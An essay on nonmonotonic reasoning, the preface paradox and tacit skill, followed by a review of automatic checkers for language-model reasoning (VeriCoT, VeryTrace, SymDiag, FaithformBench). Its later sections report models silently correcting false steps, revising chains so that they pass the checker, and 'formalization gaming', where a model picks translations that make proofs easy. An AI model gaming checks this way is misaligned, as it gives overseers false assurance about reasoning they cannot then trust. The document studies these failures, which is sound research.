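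Classical entailment cannot represent a conclusion that appears and disappears like this. If $\Phi$ entails $q$, then $\Phi$ together with any new fact $r$ also entails $q$, because $q$ is true in every case where $\Phi$ is true, including those where $r$ is also true. Logicians call this property monotonicity. It holds even when $r$ contradicts $\Phi$, since contradictory premises entail everything.

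Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, drops the property. It adds rules of the following form to ordinary logic:

$$\frac{\text{Bird}(x) : \text{Flies}(x)}{\text{Flies}(x)}$$

This means that if $x$ is a bird, and $x$ flying is consistent with everything else accepted, one may conclude that $x$ flies. Suppose the ordinary premises are that all penguins are birds, that no penguin flies, and that Tweety is a bird. These premises do not imply that Tweety does not fly, so the default applies and yields the conclusion that Tweety flies. Now add the premise that Tweety is a penguin. The premises now imply that Tweety does not fly, so the default no longer applies and the earlier conclusion no longer follows. In classical logic, with "all birds fly" in place of the default, adding the same premise would make the premises contradictory.

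Schaefer extends the example by giving Tweety a jetpack, so that Tweety flies again. The formalization above cannot handle this case, because it states without exception that no penguin flies. That premise would have to become a default too. Two defaults would then apply to an ordinary penguin, one concluding that it flies and the other that it doesn't, and someone would have to add that the rule about penguins takes priority over the rule about birds.

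### What follows and what to believe

Suppose someone believes that the library is open on Tuesdays and that today is Tuesday. These beliefs entail that the library is open, but the person arrives to find the doors locked. It is sensible for them to give up one of the two beliefs, and logic does not require them to go on believing that the library is open.

Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) distinguishes entailment, which is a relation between statements, from reasoning, which changes what someone believes. Rules for one are not rules for the other. An argument can show that certain beliefs entail a conclusion without showing whether to accept the conclusion or drop one of the beliefs. Harman also noted that any belief entails endless trivial ones, and nobody should spend time collecting them. For example, "it is Tuesday" entails "it is Tuesday or it is raining".

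Defenders of logic as a guide to belief can accept all of this and still make the weaker claim that one should not believe a set of premises while disbelieving a conclusion they entail. The person at the library door has to change some belief, but logic doesn't determine which one. David Makinson's preface paradox, published in 1965, challenges even this weaker claim.

An author writes a book containing 100 claims, having checked each with care. In the preface she writes that the book no doubt contains errors. Suppose each claim is 99% likely to be true, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are true is

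$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

She has excellent reason to believe each of her 100 claims. She also has reason to believe the remark in her preface that at least one of them is false, which is about 63% likely. The claims and the remark cannot all be true, so she seems to be both reasonable and inconsistent. It would be odd to tell her to withdraw either the remark or a claim she has no particular reason to doubt.

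One reply keeps consistency by denying that she believes all 101 statements outright. She is 99% confident in each claim and 37% confident that they are all true, and these levels of confidence are consistent. On this view, though, people believe very little outright. Mark Kaplan offers a bolder defence of consistency. He argues that we often criticize people by deriving a contradiction from their beliefs, and that if inconsistent beliefs were acceptable, they could admit the contradiction and change nothing.

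### How uncertainty adds up

Both the paradox and Kaplan's reply become clearer with a result by the logician Ernest Adams. Call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty. Adams showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

$$u(q) \le u(p_1) + u(p_2) + \dots + u(p_n).$$

If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability that the conclusion is false therefore cannot exceed the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false, because that sum is at least the probability that one or more premises are false.

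If a valid argument has 20 premises, each 97% likely, their chances of being false add up to $20 \times 3\% = 60\%$, so validity guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 40% likely. The probability is that low only if no two premises are ever false together and the conclusion is false whenever a premise is. If the premises are independent, they are all true with probability $0.97^{20} \approx 54\%$, and the conclusion is at least that likely. It may be much more likely, since it can be true even when a premise is false. A long valid argument can therefore give little support to its conclusion even when each premise is well supported. For the author's 100 claims, the chances of being false add up to 100%, so validity alone guarantees nothing about a conclusion that needs all of them.

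The same reasoning shows how much a contradiction matters. If several statements contradict each other, at least one must be false, so their uncertainties add up to at least 100%. When three statements conflict, at least one has an uncertainty of a third or more, which is a serious objection to being sure of all three. But 101 conflicting statements can each be about 99% likely. Kaplan is therefore right that contradictions matter in ordinary arguments, which have few premises, and the author can still believe each claim in her book while saying in the preface that at least one is wrong.

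Pollock, in *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995), rejected the view that doubts accumulate in this way. He held that an argument is as strong as its weakest link if no evidence counts against it, so 20 equally strong premises support a conclusion as well as one does. That fits how people often treat long arguments. It would conflict with the arithmetic above if strength meant probability, but Pollock denied that strength means probability.

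### Skill that nobody has put into words

So far, someone could state every rule of inference, such as the warrant about Bermuda. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi claimed that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how. If a doctor recognises an illness in the same way, the reasoning may be good even though there is no premise to write down.

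Gilbert Ryle argued that some knowledge has to be a practical ability rather than knowledge of rules. Suppose that acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first. Picking a relevant rule and seeing how it applies can itself be done well or badly, so it would require consulting another rule, and so on without end. Ryle connected this regress with Carroll's Tortoise, who knows every premise but cannot reason. Brandom agrees, and describes understanding a concept as a practical ability to tell which inferences involving it are good.

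The regress shows that a reasoner need not consult a description of their skill, but such a description may still exist. Polanyi himself gave one for riding a bicycle. For a given angle of tilt, the rider steers along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, but it describes what they do. Jerry Fodor argued more generally in 1968 that psychologists may be able to write down the rules for a skill even when the person who has the skill cannot state them.

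The reply refutes the claim that tacit skill cannot be described. It is less helpful for finding premises, because an accurate description may not contain any. For example, a face-recognition program is a complete description of one way to recognise faces, but it consists of millions of numbers, none of which is a reason to think that a particular face belongs to a friend.

### What other logics can capture

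Default logic suits rules that people state with exceptions, which are common in law. Antoniou gives the German rule that a foreigner who commits a crime is usually expelled, with an exception for political refugees, and the presumption that an accused person is innocent. Such rules are not much harder to formalize than strict ones, but they are much harder to check. A default applies only if the opposite conclusion does not follow, so a program has to establish that the opposite conclusion has no proof. Because first-order logic is undecidable, there may be correct default conclusions that no search can confirm. A verdict also has to be rechecked when someone adds a premise, whereas a classical proof remains valid.

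Default logic also has trouble when defaults conflict. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both. The logic then gives two sets of conclusions, and the user must accept either one or only what they share. Mott's *Default non-monotonic logic* discusses a criticism by Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, whose best-known example is about a loaded gun. Someone loads the gun, waits, and fires at Fred. Given the default that things stay as they are unless something changes them, the logic allows the expected outcome, in which Fred dies, but also one in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and he survives. Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* (1994) describes other cases that all the theories of the time, including his own, tended to get wrong.

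Argumentation logics handle the match better. Phan Minh Dung's 1995 version takes as input a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The argument about the electromagnetic field attacks the argument that the match will light because someone struck it, and the argument about the Faraday cage attacks the field argument. Nothing attacks the cage argument, so one accepts it and rejects the field argument. The original argument then has no surviving attacker, so one accepts it too. Adding an argument about missing oxygen reverses the result again. The example is Brandom's, but Schaefer argues that Brandom's own theory cannot reproduce this pattern. Someone must still supply the attacks, because the logic only works out which arguments survive and contains no information about whether a magnetic field affects a match.

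Probability captures degrees of support, which the other two mostly leave out. One can consistently hold that a bird very probably flies and that a penguin almost certainly does not, so exceptions need no special rule. But the probabilities need a source, and there can be a great many of them. Fully describing how 20 true-or-false statements bear on one another takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ probabilities, unless one assumes that many of the statements are independent. One can avoid numbers by reading "birds fly" only as "the probability that a bird flies is very high", but then one can no longer conclude that yellow birds probably fly, since they might be the exception.

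Analogy and inference to the best explanation fit all three systems badly. Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, resists turning analogies into deductions or generalizations. The argument about marijuana and alcohol shows why, since people can find the comparison persuasive before settling on any rule that covers both. A default can state that one should accept the best available hypothesis, but the user still has to decide which hypothesis is best, which was the difficult part of the reasoning.

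## Trials of automatic checkers on step-by-step answers

The written reasoning of language models mixes deductions with general knowledge, guesses and asides. Several groups have run checkers on such text to see how much of it passes. Feng and colleagues tested their checker, VeriCoT, on three sets of questions about quite different subjects. ProofWriter (400 questions) gives small sets of invented facts and rules, such as "if something is big then it visits the rabbit", with statements to prove or disprove. BioASQ (340 questions) asks biomedical questions and supplies abstracts of research papers. SARA (367 questions) asks how sections of tax law apply to short descriptions of cases.

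### How VeriCoT checks a chain

VeriCoT keeps a list of accepted formulas, which is empty at the start, and takes the chain one step at a time:

1. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translates the step into a formula. If it fails repeatedly, the step is "untranslatable".
2. The solver Z3 tests whether the list rules the step out. If so, the step is a "contradiction".
3. Z3 tests whether the list entails the step. If so, the step passes and joins the list.
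4. If neither is the case, the language model proposes premises from the question, the document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them, drops any that contradict the list, and repeats the entailment test. If the step still does not follow, it is "ungrounded".

A chain passes only if every step does.

The translator reuses names it has already defined. In the example about Charlie's benefits, the vocabulary from the first step cannot express age, so the translator's first attempt at the second step, that he is at most 18 in 2023, fails. The translator succeeds after defining a function for a person's age in a given year.

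The third step is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. The document's rule is broader and covers children under 21. VeriCoT adds that rule as a premise, and the step follows because anyone aged 18 or younger is under 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then follows from the list without another premise.

Feng and colleagues mistakenly treat the claim that Charlie is at most 15 as a contradiction. Under these definitions, the claim is ungrounded unless the language model supplies a premise that makes it follow.

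The label also depends on what is on the list. In one ProofWriter chain, the model wrote that the mouse eats the tiger and that "no other eating relationships exist". The problem states that the rabbit eats the dog, so the claim, as VeriCoT formalized it, contradicts the problem. But no earlier step had used the fact about the rabbit, so it was not on the list, and VeriCoT labelled the step ungrounded rather than contradictory. The chain would have failed with either label, but for the same reason a false claim could pass if a generated premise supports it and the sentence that refutes it is not on the list.

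One BioASQ chain, about pores in cell membranes called connexin hemichannels, contains a real contradiction. It states that the pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and later that they let through large therapeutic molecules. VeriCoT had added the common-sense premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, so Z3 rejected the later step. Both claims have some basis in the abstracts supplied with the question, so the model may have copied the contradiction from them.

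### How many chains pass

Fewer than half the chains passed, even on ProofWriter. The last row of the table is a calculation from the published figures, explained below.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | Tax law (SARA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Chains that passed without generated premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Correct answers, all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
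| Correct answers, chains that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers, chains that failed | 61% | 80% | 79% |

The chains that Feng and colleagues print have four or five steps. If a tax-law chain had five steps and each step passed independently, a 15.2% pass rate for chains would mean that about 69% of steps passed.

"Ungrounded" was the most common failure. Some failures had little to do with the argument. The mouse chain reached the right answer without using its claim about other eating relationships. A tax-law chain included a remark, also unnecessary for the answer, that there "might be jurisdictional implications". It failed as untranslatable because VeriCoT's formal language cannot express possibility.

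Another difficulty with ProofWriter is that part of the sample follows a closed-world convention, under which a statement counts as false if the rules do not prove it. Classical logic has no such convention, so a solver needs the extra premise that nothing else is true. This probably lowered VeriCoT's pass rate on what should be its easiest material.

Almost no chains passed without generated premises. In tax law, 0.6% did, or about two chains. This version of the test was lenient in one respect, since only inferences had to be entailed, and steps that drew on the document or on common sense needed only to be consistent with the other steps. The low pass rates are therefore good evidence that models leave out premises their inferences need, but they are not an exact count of these gaps because translation failures also lower them.

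VeriCoT passed more chains than the two other checkers in the trial. Explanation-Refiner, which uses a theorem prover to correct explanations over several rounds, passed between 1.5% and 14.8%, and a simpler method that translates steps directly for the solver passed between 4.8% and 10.0%. But a higher pass rate is an improvement only if the extra chains should have passed, and a checker that can add premises can raise its pass rate by adding worse premises.

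Feng and colleagues used a language model to judge the premises. Depending on the dataset, the model classified 87.3% to 96.4% of the premises attributed to the source text as supported by it, and 83.9% to 93.0% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. These rates are fairly high, but a chain depends on all its premises. If a chain used five premises, each with an independent 90% chance of being acceptable, all five would be acceptable in 59% of cases.

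Some premises only restate the step they are meant to support. One tax-law chain included the step that section 3306(c)(1) covers all agricultural labor. To support this, VeriCoT added the premise that anyone who performs agricultural labor is covered by section 3306(c)(1), and attributed it to common sense. The copied premise in Charlie's example was harmless because it came from the question, but common sense cannot establish what a section of tax law covers.

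### What a pass reveals about the answer

Feng and colleagues define precision as the share of chains passed by VeriCoT whose final answer is correct. On every dataset, this is higher than the share of all chains with a correct final answer, and they conclude that a pass strongly predicts a correct answer. Nobody labelled the individual steps, so the trial did not measure how often VeriCoT's verdicts on them were right.

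The better comparison is between chains that passed and chains that failed. On ProofWriter, 75.8% of all chains had a correct answer, and 42.5% of all chains both passed and had a correct answer. The other 33.3% must be among the 54.8% that failed, so the accuracy of failed chains is

$$\frac{75.8 - 42.5}{100 - 45.2} \approx 61\%.$$

The same calculation gives 80% for BioASQ and 79% for tax law. A pass therefore raises the chance of a correct answer by 33 percentage points on ProofWriter, 4 on BioASQ and 8 on tax law.

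Only about 86 BioASQ chains and 56 tax-law chains passed. With so few, a difference of 4 points is uninformative, and one of 8 points could also be chance. The trial therefore does not establish that passing is strong evidence of a correct answer outside ProofWriter, which uses invented rules. A likely reason is that a ProofWriter answer depends entirely on the given rules, so a broken derivation usually leads to a wrong answer. A model can get a biomedical question right from what it learned in training, even if its written argument is poor.

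A failure is even less informative for BioASQ and tax law. VeriCoT rejected the chains for about three quarters of the correct BioASQ answers and five sixths of the correct tax law answers. Some of those chains may have contained bad steps, but without labels for the steps, one cannot tell how many did and how many only left something out or used a word the translator could not handle.

### Rewriting chains until they pass

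VeriCoT can return its verdicts to the model and have it revise the chain. After one such revision, pass rates rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ and from 15.2% to 25.2% on tax law. But answer accuracy hardly changed, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on tax law.

The printed examples suggest how this happens. The model deleted the claim about other eating relationships, which was an improvement. It also deleted the step about jurisdiction, including the remark that the statute fragment contains nothing about geographical limits, which a lawyer might have wanted to keep. If a checker cannot translate statements of doubt, revising text to pass the checker favors leaving them out.

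The revised chain about hemichannels is worse. It still limits every hemichannel to molecules of 1,000 daltons, and a premise still puts every large molecule above that size. Yet it also classes Cx43 channels as hemichannels and claims that they let through both small and large molecules. A reader would see the same conflict as before. The formulas avoid a contradiction because none of them states that a large molecule exists. Once the last step adds that some Cx43 channel can deliver drugs, they are consistent only if there are no large molecules at all. The printed premises do not entail that step, since none of them states that a Cx43 channel exists. Feng and colleagues nevertheless present this chain as one that passed.

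Revision had its largest effect on the version without generated premises, raising it from 3.3% to 30.7% on ProofWriter, from 2.9% to 29.7% on BioASQ and from 0.6% to 16.1% on tax law. Presumably the model added the missing premises to the chain, where they only had to be consistent. If so, many gaps were easy to fill once identified, but filling a gap does not show that the new premise is true.

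Feng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on chains that had passed the check. It scored 51.1% on ProofWriter, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen chains, and 79.7% on BioASQ, compared with 78.5%. They attribute the gain to the larger share of correct answers among passed chains. If so, the check is most useful when the correct answers are unknown, since otherwise one could select chains by their answers directly.

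### Calculating what can be calculated

VeriCoT rejects a chain if any part of it cannot be translated. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) instead has an ordinary program check the parts it can and sends the rest to a language model. Its translator sorts the steps into assumptions, calculations, deductions and a conclusion. The program recomputes calculations such as $x = 2 \times 15$ and compares the results with those in the chain. It also checks that no step relies on a later one and tests any problem constraints that the translator could write as code, such as a rule that a robot must never enter a certain square.

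For a deduction, the translator lists the premises and names a rule of inference. A language model then judges whether the claim follows by that rule. The deductions are in a logical format, but no solver tests them. Zhong and colleagues mention solvers and provers as future work.

They split the translation into two model calls. The first extracts the facts and constraints from the problem without seeing the chain, and the second translates the chain. With a single call, the translator might leave out a constraint that the chain breaks. This error is related to silent correction, in which a translator turns an invalid step into a true formal statement. The split raised success from 88.4% to 94.7% on 150 planning tasks but made results slightly worse on family relations.

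How much the program could check depended on the subject. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it handled 80.7% of calculation checks and 10.8% of constraint checks. On planning routes for a robot, it handled 62% to 71% of calculation checks and 36% to 43% of constraint checks. On CLUTRR, which asks how people in a short story are related, it handled 2.8% and 0.8%, respectively. Zhong and colleagues do not state what total each percentage refers to, and the two figures for the smallest planning tasks add up to more than 100%, so readers cannot combine the percentages into a single share of the reasoning.

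The CLUTRR figures reflect the checker's design more than the limits of logic. Family relations follow strict rules that a solver could easily apply, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother. VeryTrace's program evaluates expressions and has no way to apply such rules, so nearly everything went to the language model.

To see what the program contributed, Zhong and colleagues replaced its checks of calculations and constraints with more judgments by the language model. The number of AIME problems solved fell from 27 to 25 out of 30, the same as with no checking. On planning tasks, with 100 at each size, the number solved rose from 98 to 99 at the smallest size but fell from 91 to 84 and from 82 to 77 at the two larger sizes. The program seems to help most when there are many states to keep track of, though the differences are small.

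Unlike Feng's group, they also tested their checker on solutions with known errors. On the school arithmetic problems in ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical reasoning, it accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. These are good results, but a program that recalculates has its greatest advantage on school arithmetic.

### Checks for consistency during a puzzle

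In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) check a model's reasoning while the model is still working. The model makes one small claim at a time, such as that Alice has the cat. A program keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities, crosses the cat off for everyone else, and rejects any claim that leaves somebody with no option. On 14 logic puzzles that they wrote, Claude Haiku solved none with an ordinary chain of thought and 12 with this check. It solved all 14 when the program also showed it which open question had the fewest remaining options.

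The check only compares claims with each other. The program does not contain the clues, so it can accept a made-up claim, as Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge.

The hints mattered more than the check. In a repeated experiment, the success rate was 100% with hints alone and 72% with the check alone. The model's main problem on these puzzles was apparently going around in circles, which a verdict on each claim does not fix. On six scheduling problems, however, the model solved five without hints and four with them. All these test sets are very small, and *SymStep* reports a fault in the program that read the answers of a larger model, Claude Sonnet, in the baseline runs, so its comparisons need repeating.

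### Logical structure without a formal language

Research mathematics is hard to check formally because the libraries of proof assistants lack much of the material it builds on. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, keep the proof in ordinary language but give it the structure of a formal one. A language model splits the proof into modules, each containing its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks whether each module's argument establishes its conclusion, and may assume the earlier results that the module uses. Another call to the model picks out which of the reported objections matter. The procedure can be repeated, in which case a proof must pass every run.

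One example is a flawed solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An earlier result in the solution is that a certain set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign, but the set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies only the first statement. This difference is easy to overlook in a long proof, but the model detected it when the lemma's premises included the text of the earlier result.

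Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with a model that judges the whole proof at once:

- On *Hard2Verify*, 200 proofs written by AI systems for competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the modular one flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof.
- On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, both missed roughly 40% of the known errors, although the modular method found more of them.
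- On 16 research-level proofs by AI systems, in which mathematicians had identified 24 errors, a single run of the modular method found 66% of the errors and the whole-proof judge found 54%. About three-quarters of the objections were right in both cases.

The difference on the last set is about three errors, but it goes in the same direction on all three sets. Larger models also showed a difference in that direction when the experimenters tried them on some of the papers.

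The method gives no guarantee, because a language model both writes and judges the modules, and a faulty rewriting can hide an error just as a faulty formula can. The results still indicate that part of the benefit of formal checking comes from writing out each step's premises and judging the step from those alone, which doesn't require a solver. Ling's group had already found in 2023 that ChatGPT judged steps better this way.

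### Checkers against human labels

Testing a checker requires comparing its verdicts on steps with human judgments of the same steps. Jacovi (2024) introduced REVEAL, an early set of human labels for the steps in answers to general questions. The labels record whether each step is relevant, supported by the evidence, and logically correct. The automatic checkers of the time did badly, particularly at judging logic and detecting contradictions.

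Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025), in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, made a similar dataset containing only deductions and labelled each step by hand as sound or unsound. Language models detected unsound steps fairly well, and better than the symbolic methods they tried. Their own system, VANESSA, combines the two approaches and did better than the symbolic methods but not as well as the language models.

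Differences in wording cause many of the failures of symbolic checkers. Suppose a rule applies to anyone who owns a car, and the text says that Maria has a car. A symbolic checker treats "owns" and "has" as unrelated labels, so it does not apply the rule to Maria. VANESSA uses a language model to decide which phrases correspond before it applies logic. *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2025) adapts VANESSA to answer questions. The more symbolic version was usually right when it found an answer, but it missed many answers because of differences in phrasing.

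The *LogicGraph* comparison had the opposite result, with a theorem prover agreeing with humans more often than language-model judges did, probably because puzzles generated from formulas have regular wording. The two results suggest that a solver is more reliable than language-model judges at checking a step that has been correctly translated into formal logic, and that the translation is the difficult part.

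Sadeddine and Suchanek still argue for symbolic checking because they think a verifier should be transparent. When VANESSA accepts a step, a person can inspect the proof and see which phrases it treated as equivalent, whereas a language model's verdict comes with nothing comparable to inspect. This argument is reasonable when someone will inspect the proof, but a user who only reads the verdict is better off with whichever method makes fewer mistakes.

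### Separating translation errors from reasoning errors

If a checker rejects a step, either the step or its translation may be at fault. *SymDiag* tries to tell which by having a language model encode each chain of reasoning twice in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. For one version, the model translates the text directly. For the other, it first restates each step more strictly to bring out hidden assumptions, then translates the restatement. An auditing stage compares the facts, constraints and claims in the two versions. If they differ a lot, or if the failure disappears after a small change that fits the text, such as renaming a variable, *SymDiag* counts the failure as a translation error.

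For example, a problem might include the sentence "The courier sends a parcel by air only if it is insured." If one version translates this as "if insured, then by air" and the other as "if by air, then insured", the conflict shows that one translation is wrong. If both versions contain the same mistake, the comparison misses it. This is a serious limitation because the same language model writes both versions and may well misread the same sentence twice. The rule for combining the versions is also lenient, since a chain passes if all its steps pass in either version.

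Before the auditing, 53.4% of cases passed, 20.1% failed as translation errors, 5.5% failed when the program ran, and the remaining 21% failed for logical reasons. After several rounds, 81.4% passed, and most of the remaining 18.6% were logical failures. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from repairing programs that had not worked. However, *SymDiag* counts only syntax errors in the Prolog code as translation errors in these figures, so their near disappearance does not show that the remaining programs have the same meaning as the text.

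The system achieved an F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, of 70.7 out of 100 on 240 manually checked chains from mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. It scored higher than a panel of language-model judges and the other methods compared. The task was to separate good chains from bad ones, and any chain with a wrong final answer counted as bad. The score therefore partly measures how well the system detects wrong answers, which a checker can sometimes do without finding the faulty step.

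### Fallacies in everyday arguments

Researchers have also applied this technique to people's arguments. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which Feng and colleagues cite among earlier work on symbolic checking, translates ordinary language into first-order logic and tests the method on detecting logical fallacies. Fallacies suit this method because some are invalid forms, like the bus argument with its second premise and conclusion swapped, and a solver can produce a counterexample to them.

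An entailment test cannot distinguish other fallacies from good inductive reasoning. Someone who concludes that all dog owners are friendly after meeting two friendly ones commits a hasty generalization, and the solver will report that the conclusion does not follow. It will report the same about a doctor who expects the next patient to tolerate a drug because 10,000 earlier patients did. The arguments differ in the strength of their evidence, which the test does not measure. A checker that treats every failure of entailment as a fallacy would reject most of the defeasible reasoning that people rightly rely on.

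A solver can also make the opposite mistake and accept a bad argument. "This letter is genuine, because it is genuine" is a textbook fallacy because its premise is the same as its conclusion. For the same reason it is logically valid, so a solver will accept it without any added premises.

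## Tests of the translation into formal language

A proof assistant will compile a formal statement that follows the rules of the formal language, such as defining every name and not adding a number to a sentence. Compiling doesn't show that the statement has the right meaning. For example, Lean would compile either `leavesBefore ferry noon` or `leavesAfter ferry noon` as a translation of "The ferry leaves before noon".

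A formal statement that Lean can prove may still mistranslate the original step. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a step concluding that a line segment is 12 units long, when its length is 13. GPT-5.2 translated the step as $12 = 12$, which Lean proves immediately but which doesn't mention the line segment. Provability is the wrong goal for a checker's translations, because a faithful translation of a wrong step is a false statement.

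### Correct steps and their altered versions

Most earlier tests of translators used only correct statements, so they could not show what happens to errors. Cornish and colleagues tested both correct and incorrect statements. They started with ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, which range from school arithmetic to olympiads. Language models wrote the solutions and human experts checked them. Cornish and colleagues kept the 1,179 solutions without errors and used GPT-5.2 to split each solution into steps and list the earlier steps that each step relies on.

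This gave 15,082 steps. The experimenters dropped 2,298 of them (about 15%) that only introduced something, as in "let $x = 5$", because these contain nothing to prove. (Many of VeriCoT's "untranslatable" steps, by contrast, do make claims.) For each of the remaining 12,784 steps, GPT-5.2 wrote a second version containing a plausible mistake, such as changing $2 \times 54 = 108$ to $2 \times 54 = 118$. Three language models judged that 97.8% of the changes did make the step wrong, and on a sample of 219 steps human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict 95.9% of the time.

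Eight models translated both versions of every step into Lean. Four were small and trained for this work (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun), and four were general models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus). Another model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, then tried to prove each formal statement and its negation. Lean checked the proofs, so a proof that passed settles whether the formal statement is true.

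*Error induction* occurs when the translation turns a correct step into a false statement. One step stated that the three roots $a$, $b$ and $c$ of $x^3 + 3x - 1$ satisfy $a^3 + b^3 + c^3 = 3$. Herald's translation kept the premise $abc = 1$ but dropped the condition that the numbers are roots. The values $1$, $-1$ and $-1$ satisfy that premise, but their cubes add up to $-1$, so a checker using this translation would reject a sound step.

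In a *silent correction*, the translation turns a wrong step into a true statement. When StepFun received the step claiming that $2 \times 54 = 118$, it wrote a theorem with 108 instead. A checker would then pass the step, and its output would not show the mistake in the original text.

*Semantic drift* covers translations that change the meaning without either of these effects. Cornish and colleagues imagine a translator that turns every valid step into $0 = 0$ and every invalid one into $0 = 1$. It would get a perfect score on their test while translating nothing. (It would also make an excellent checker, but only because it would already have to know which steps are valid.)

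### A lower bound on unfaithful translation

Let $E$ be the share of original steps whose translation the prover refutes, and $S$ the share of altered steps whose translation it proves. Let $F$ be the share of all inputs, original and altered, for which the translator produces no well-formed statement. The share of inputs that a translator handles unfaithfully is then at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}E + \tfrac{1}{2}S + F.$$

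The bound uses half of $E$ and half of $S$ because each concerns only half of the inputs. Suppose a translator receives 1,000 original and 1,000 altered steps. The prover refutes 40 of the original steps and proves 300 of the altered ones, and the translator produces nothing usable for 120 of the 2,000 steps. Then $E = 4\%$, $S = 30\%$ and $F = 6\%$, so the bound is $2\% + 15\% + 6\% = 23\%$. Counting directly gives the same result, since $40 + 300 + 120 = 460$ of the 2,000 inputs failed.

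The true figure may be higher, because the test misses semantic drift and the prover may not find a proof that exists. The prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, is a small model and had only two attempts at each statement. The bound assumes that nearly all the original steps are valid and nearly all the altered ones are invalid, which the checks on the data support.

However, the combined figure can mislead someone choosing a translator. A second translator with $E = 4\%$, $S = 4\%$ and $F = 25\%$ would have a bound of 29%, so it would look worse than the one above. But it would let through 4% of the wrong steps, while the first lets through 30%. When a translator produces nothing, the user at least knows that the step is unchecked. For checking reasoning, $S$ is therefore the figure to look at first.

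### How a number type can make a false step provable

In another problem, $x$ is a real number with $3^x = 5$, so $3^{x+2} = 9 \times 5 = 45$. Kimina translated this correctly. In the version with the answer altered to 51, Kimina declared $x$ to be a natural number (a whole number from 0 up).

No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, because $3^1 = 3$ and $3^2 = 9$. The premise is therefore false for every $x$, and the formal statement is true whatever value it gives for $3^{x+2}$. Lean accepts a proof that $3^{x+2} = 51$, and would accept one that it equals 1,000. All the symbols a reader would look at are right, and the only error is that $x$ is declared as a natural number.

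A test for contradictory premises would catch this case. It would not catch a similar one from Qwen Plus, in which the altered step was

$$\frac{1}{n^2+5n+4} = \frac{1}{(n+2)(n+3)}.$$

The equation is wrong, since $(n+2)(n+3) = n^2 + 5n + 6$. Qwen Plus also declared $n$ to be a natural number, and Lean's division of natural numbers discards the remainder, so 1 divided by any larger number is 0. Both sides are therefore 0, so the false equation becomes a theorem and a solver has no contradiction to find.

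### Which translators corrected errors

All four specialised translators silently corrected many steps, and Goedel did so most often on the three harder sets of problems. Goedel was also the best of the four at translating correct steps, and the only one that produced a usable statement more than 90% of the time on the harder sets, which gave it the lowest combined figure. Cornish and colleagues suspect that silent correction is a side effect of training these models to write statements that have proofs. This is plausible, but four models are weak evidence for a general trade-off between translating correct steps well and preserving the errors in incorrect ones.

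The general models corrected fewer errors, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower combined figure than Goedel on every set. The trade-off is therefore avoidable. But the prompt for the general models told them not to correct mathematical mistakes and included examples of false statements translated exactly as written. Part of their advantage may come from that prompt, which would help anyone building a checker, because a prompt is much easier to change than a model.

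The experimenters repeated the test of the specialised translators, this time using a simple program to alter the steps by changing numbers and operators. The results were similar except for Goedel, whose altered steps became provable 9 to 11 percentage points more often on the harder sets. Cornish and colleagues think Goedel could more easily detect and correct these cruder mistakes. The program also sometimes left a step true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", but that cannot explain the whole increase, because the other translators' figures rose by at most 5 points.

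Some of the cases counted as silent correction are debatable. In one, the original step stated that change equals the amount paid minus the total cost, and the altered version replaced "minus" with "plus". Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the wrong equation as both a premise and the conclusion, which makes the check useless. However, the step reads like a definition of "change", and proofs normally assume definitions.

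### When one model writes both the statement and the proof

FaithformBench uses different models for translation and proof. If one model does both, it could choose a translation that makes the proof easy. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, call this formalization gaming. They count a translation error as gaming if it makes possible a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed, whether or not the model intended it.

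One study gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 a set of 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. In the unified setting, the model wrote the premises as Lean axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof), wrote the conclusion as a theorem and tried to prove it, all in one response. In some runs the model chose its own answer. In others the prompt told it to prove "true" or to prove "false", although it could report failure. A third version added pressure by hinting that a literal translation might not be enough.

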